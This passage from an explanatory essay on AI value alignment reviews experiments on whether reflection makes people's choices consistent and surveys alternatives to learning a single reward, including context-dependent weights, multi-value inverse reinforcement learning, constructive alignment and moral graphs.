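Leonard Savage, who built a leading version of expected utility theory, made choices that violated it when he first saw Allais's problem. In his version, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. He then imagined that a draw from 100 tickets decided every prize. In each problem, 89 tickets paid the same whichever gamble he picked, so only the other 11 mattered. Both problems therefore reduced to a third, which was whether he would exchange a sure $500,000 for a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he reversed his second choice and said he had corrected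 an error. He had let his feelings about the third problem overrule his feelings about one of the original two. Infante and colleagues reply that nothing shows this was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tested whether other people would do as Savage did. They explained six rules of rational choice using coloured circles, and asked people whether they wanted each rule to make a choice for them or to choose for themselves. People adopted the rules about 85% of the time, but the opposite rules, such as one that required circular preferences, only about 10% of the time. The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had adopted a rule broke it about as often as those who had not.

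Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people where their own choices conflicted with a rule they had adopted. People changed the choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left both unchanged in just over a third.

Gabriel Bayle, Dimitri Dubois and Simon Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data one rule at a time. They compared how often people revised their choices to fit a standard rule with how often they revised them to fit its opposite. The difference was reliable only for transitivity and for the rule that someone who picks an option from three should still pick it when one of the other two is removed. Their new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects. They found no such evidence for independence, the rule that Savage changed his mind to satisfy, and suggest that people may not notice when they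 break the more complicated rules. Other researchers have found that people go on breaking independence even after hearing Savage's argument.

This supports part of the reflective claim. Many people who noticed that their preferences were circular, as Ines does, would probably revise them, which would give them a ranking. Expected utility also requires independence, and the evidence that reflection changes people's choices there is much weaker.

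One of the four rules without reliable support was that someone who picks one option over another should always do so, and Mara breaks this rule. But these people chose between lotteries with prizes of at most $30, and nobody showed them what they had wanted in a different mood. A closer test would show people the snacks they had ordered for the same time of day, once when full and once when hungry, and ask which order should stand. Half would decide after lunch and half at five o'clock. If both groups mostly kept the fruit, that would be good evidence for a considered preference that hunger obscures. If each group kept the order that matched its current state, the choice between orders would also depend on hunger, and reflection would not have resolved the disagreement.

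## What a learner could recover instead of one reward

If Mara keeps wanting fruit after lunch and a doughnut at five, no matter how long she thinks about it, a learner won't find one true ranking of her preferences. It could still learn how her wants vary with her state, which values she weighs against each other, how she came to hold those values, or what she expects from someone whose job is to help her.

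Most alignment research has looked for preferences on a single scale. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. The last figure is partly due to how they chose the papers. They started from four highly cited papers and collected work that cited them, and three of the four were about learning from human feedback, which normally involves maximising a reward. Their reviewers agreed with each other on 84% of judgements about utility maximisation and 75% about whether a paper defined values, but only 51% about whether it treated values as fixed. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), which analyses 172 papers, also criticises missing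 definitions, but of value alignment rather than values.

### Where one reward is enough

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject preferences as the general target of alignment, accept a single reward in narrow tasks. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they usually know how much quality they would give up for a lower price, or how much comfort for a shorter journey. They are already weighing everything on one scale, so a learner can reasonably try to recover it. A reward function is also far more compact than a list of every comparison someone has made, and more useful for predicting choices they haven't faced. For example, fitting one reward to millions of trips improved route planning in Google Maps.

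The reward may not carry over to other tasks, though. The weights Mara uses to choose a train are little help in deciding whether she should move to another city. A reward for each state and action also handles promises badly, because whether she should bring a colleague a doughnut today may depend on what she said last week. Engineers could add her promises to the description of the state, but they would have to know in advance which parts of her past matter.

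### Weights that change with the situation

A kitchen robot can safely reach across a cold stove but should keep away from a hot one. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, argue that the cook's preference for safety over speed is the same in both cases, and heat changes only how much the robot's distance from the stove matters. Their method learns the preference and the effect of context separately. For each feature, such as distance from the stove, it shows people two scenes and asks in which the robot respects that feature better, or whether there is no difference. It then asks which of two scenes they prefer overall, and uses the answers to find a fixed weight for each feature.

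Suppose reaching across the stove saves time worth 1 to the cook, and the risk subtracts twice the stove's heat, measured from 0 to 1. Reaching across is worth 1 when the stove is cold and 1 − 2 = −1 when it is fully hot, so the robot goes around a fully hot stove. At a heat of 0.3, which the robot may never have seen, reaching across is worth 0.4. For another cook, who gives risk a weight of only 0.5, the robot would reach across even a fully hot stove. It would have to learn her weight but not relearn how heat affects risk.

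In simulations, the method needed a tenth as many preference questions as a rival that learned one shared representation from several tasks. With only 5–10 questions, it was up to 15% more accurate. These counts exclude the 100 or 300 questions used to train each method beforehand, and the simulated users had exactly the structure the method assumes.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues also had 12 people teach a robot how far to keep a sharp utensil from a person and how far to stay from a stove. Participants answered 100 questions about each feature, then rated versions of the feature trained on 25, 50 or all 100 answers without knowing which was which. They preferred every trained version to the original, and their ratings levelled off beyond 50 training answers. Six participants had similar views on how sharpness should affect distance from a person, and the other six had five different views.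 The participants could answer such questions, but the study didn't test whether their answers helped the robot choose between safety and speed.

For Mara, the feature could be how much a snack relieves hunger. The numbers from the toy model of her two shards would fit if hunger scaled a doughnut's hunger relief from 0 to 2.2 units. This predicts that she will pick fruit half the time when she is half hungry. But she would make the same choices between fruit and doughnuts if hunger instead made her care less about health. Asking her when a doughnut relieves her hunger more, as well as which snack she wants, could help distinguish these explanations. Asking would not help a learner that treats hunger as hidden context, because the learner has to know when she is hungry.

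### Several values, each with its own reward

A learner could also recover a separate reward for each value a person cares about, then learn how she weighs them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) first compare how well different courses of action serve each value, to learn what that value means in a given setting. They then use inverse reinforcement learning to find the weights that best explain an agent's behaviour. In their example, a city route scores −1.8 for speed and −2.0 for fuel use, and a highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. A driver who gives speed twice the weight of fuel use values the city route at −5.6 and the highway at −5.4, so she takes the highway even though the city route is faster and speed matters more to her.

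They tested the method on simulated firefighters who balanced professional caution against saving lives at any risk, and on simulated drivers in part of Shanghai's road network. For the firefighters it recovered the weights almost exactly. For one of the drivers it got them wrong:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Recovered weights | 0.148 | 0.405 | 0.447 |

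The recovered weights still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between routes, because roads that save time there usually save fuel too. The error would matter on a road that saves one but not the other. If a new route saved one unit of fuel but took a quarter of a unit longer, it would be worse under the true weights by 0.67 × 0.25 = 0.17, but better under the recovered weights by 0.148 − 0.447 × 0.25 = 0.04. A machine that used the recovered weights to choose for the driver would therefore pick the wrong road.

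These results come from favourable conditions, since the learner had each agent's complete policy rather than a sample of its behaviour. Each agent also ends up with a single reward, because the method adds up the rewards using fixed weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future work let the weights depend on context, so that a driver could favour efficiency in general but sustainability in crowded neighbourhoods.

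A related method groups people with similar weights. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a simulated society of 28 drivers with 14 different sets of weights. The method produced between four and six groups, whose weights matched about 91% of the drivers' own comparisons. Grouping would require fewer questions in a large population, but it would treat some people as more alike than they are.

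### When the values disagree

A learner could recover a set of acceptable weightings instead of a single one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a decision in three stages: a person judges her options by each value separately, weighs these judgements against one another where she can, and then acts on a ranking that may leave some options unranked against each other. A machine that represented these gaps could act when every acceptable weighting ranked the same option first, and otherwise leave the choice to the person.

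Nadia gives her career between a third and two thirds of the weight, and scores job A at (5, 1) for career and family and job B at (1, 5). Suppose a third job scores (4, 4). It beats both on every weighting in her range, so the machine can recommend it. A job that scores (3, 3) is better than A on some weightings and worse on others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would help her make an informed choice in that case, without claiming to know which job is better.

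The weightings can also disagree because the machine has too little data about Nadia. Another question will then narrow the range, but if she is undecided, it may only push her into an answer. Letting her reply "I don't know", as some experimenters have done, would help the machine distinguish these cases. Asking works less well for Mara, because the reward that fits her when she is full disagrees with the one that fits her when she is hungry. Her answer would depend on the time of day, so the machine would still be deciding between the two rewards by choosing when to ask.

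### Learning how her values form

If experience builds values out of innate drives, a learner could try to recover that process instead of its current result. It would need to know what is innately rewarding to Mara, how rewards change her motives, and what has happened to her. All three are hard to learn. The innate rewards may be intricate, psychologists disagree about whether habits depend on past rewards or only on repetition, and nobody has a full record of anyone's childhood.

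A machine could learn a small part of the process without that record. Suppose it serves Mara's lunch and adds unfamiliar foods on days chosen at random, so that it sees how she responds to more than the foods she already likes. It could then measure how quickly her choices change. Her past choices would show only that she avoids persimmons. But if her liking for a food moves a tenth of the way towards the reward it gives her each time she eats it, and her liking for persimmons starts at 0.2 while their reward is 1, ten servings will raise her liking to 1 − 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.72.

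The same calculation could predict that Mara would come to like cigarettes. Predictions of how her values would change don't settle which changes a machine should bring about, or whether the present Mara or the later one should decide. They may also make the machine better at manipulating her.

### Governing how a machine changes people

Kanwal and Tran build constructive alignment around this problem. In their model, the situation includes a person's preferences and beliefs as well as the outside world, and all three change in response to what the system does and how it presents things. Preferences come in layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to broad values. The system should improve the person's well-being over the whole interaction, within limits on how it may change her.

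One limit is on conflict between the layers. At each moment, the model measures how much their recommended actions differ, adds up these differences over time, and forbids any course of action that takes the total above a set level. Another limit is on how much the person would object to what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with. Persimmons would probably pass both tests, but cigarettes would probably fail them, since a smoker often craves what she wishes she had never tried.

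A system could pass the second test by changing Mara until she approved of what it had done. Kanwal and Tran therefore also want to limit how far a system may shift her preferences and beliefs. They discuss a stricter rule from Micah Carroll and colleagues, which allows only actions that every version of her preferences rates at least as highly as doing nothing, but they object that following it would often mean doing nothing.

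Constructive alignment is a sketch that has not yet been tested in experiments. Nobody can observe a person's preferences and beliefs directly, and someone has to decide how much conflict or influence is too much. Although the model represents preferences as layered and changing, its target is still one quantity, the person's true well-being, which the system has to estimate. Defining well-being brings back the problem of finding a single standard.

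### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning a system with the standards that suit its role instead of with anyone's preferences. If Mara asks for a doughnut at five, a waiter should bring it, and a dietitian she has hired should probably remind her of her plan first. Neither has to know whether her real preferences are the ones she has when hungry or when full. For a general-purpose assistant, they suggest the ideal of a good assistant, who recognizes that they don't know everything about the person, leaves hard choices to that person, respects their values as well as their requests, and refuses to harm others.

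The data for this would be people's judgements of how someone in the role ought to behave. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that companies already collect such judgements when they ask raters which of two chatbot answers is more helpful or less harmful, because the raters aren't saying which answer they want for themselves. If so, some of the papers that Smart and colleagues counted as replacing values with preferences were using preferences as evidence of standards.

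In a new situation, the system would reason from the purpose of its role. The people affected would have to agree on the standards, an idea close to the resource-rational contractualism that Sydney Levine and her colleagues propose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to know what the standards for a general assistant should be, and they accept that it would still have to learn what each user wants. The assistant would therefore not need a complete ranking of Mara's preferences, but to respect both her diet and her request for a doughnut, it would need some idea of how much each matters to her.

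### What people attend to when they choose

A system can hardly respect someone's values without finding out what they are, and words such as "honesty" are too vague to help much. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, define a value by what a person pays attention to when making a choice, leaving out anything that is only a means to an end. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second expresses a value. Two honest people may attend to different things, one to how strong her evidence is and the other to how a listener could misunderstand her.

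In Klingefjord and colleagues' method, a chatbot interviews people about a particular situation and summarises what each person pays attention to on a "values card". Participants then judge which of two cards is wiser for that situation, and their judgements form a network called the "moral graph". For a new question, a system would look for the cards that people judged wisest in similar situations. The researchers tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including one about abortion. Of the participants, 89.1% felt that the process had represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not come out as the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, although nobody had labelled the women experts.

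People could agree that a value is wise for a situation without having acted on it, and someone may feel well represented by a flattering description. Klingefjord and colleagues also left it to future work to train a model on the graph. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to companies, markets and governments. They want "thick models of value", which record why a person cares about something and separate lasting values from addictions and fads. They also argue that no learner can ask about every possible comparison. To find out whether someone has integrity, it should ask about keeping a promise under pressure, but it needs some idea of what integrity is to choose that question. They acknowledge that their approach is still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

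Cards may miss what influences people at the moment of choice. Mara would probably tell the chatbot about her health and her colleagues but not the smell of doughnuts. The hunger experiments showed that attention can be measured. Researchers could make cards with people after lunch, then track their eyes as they chose snacks at five, to see whether they still looked at what they had said mattered.
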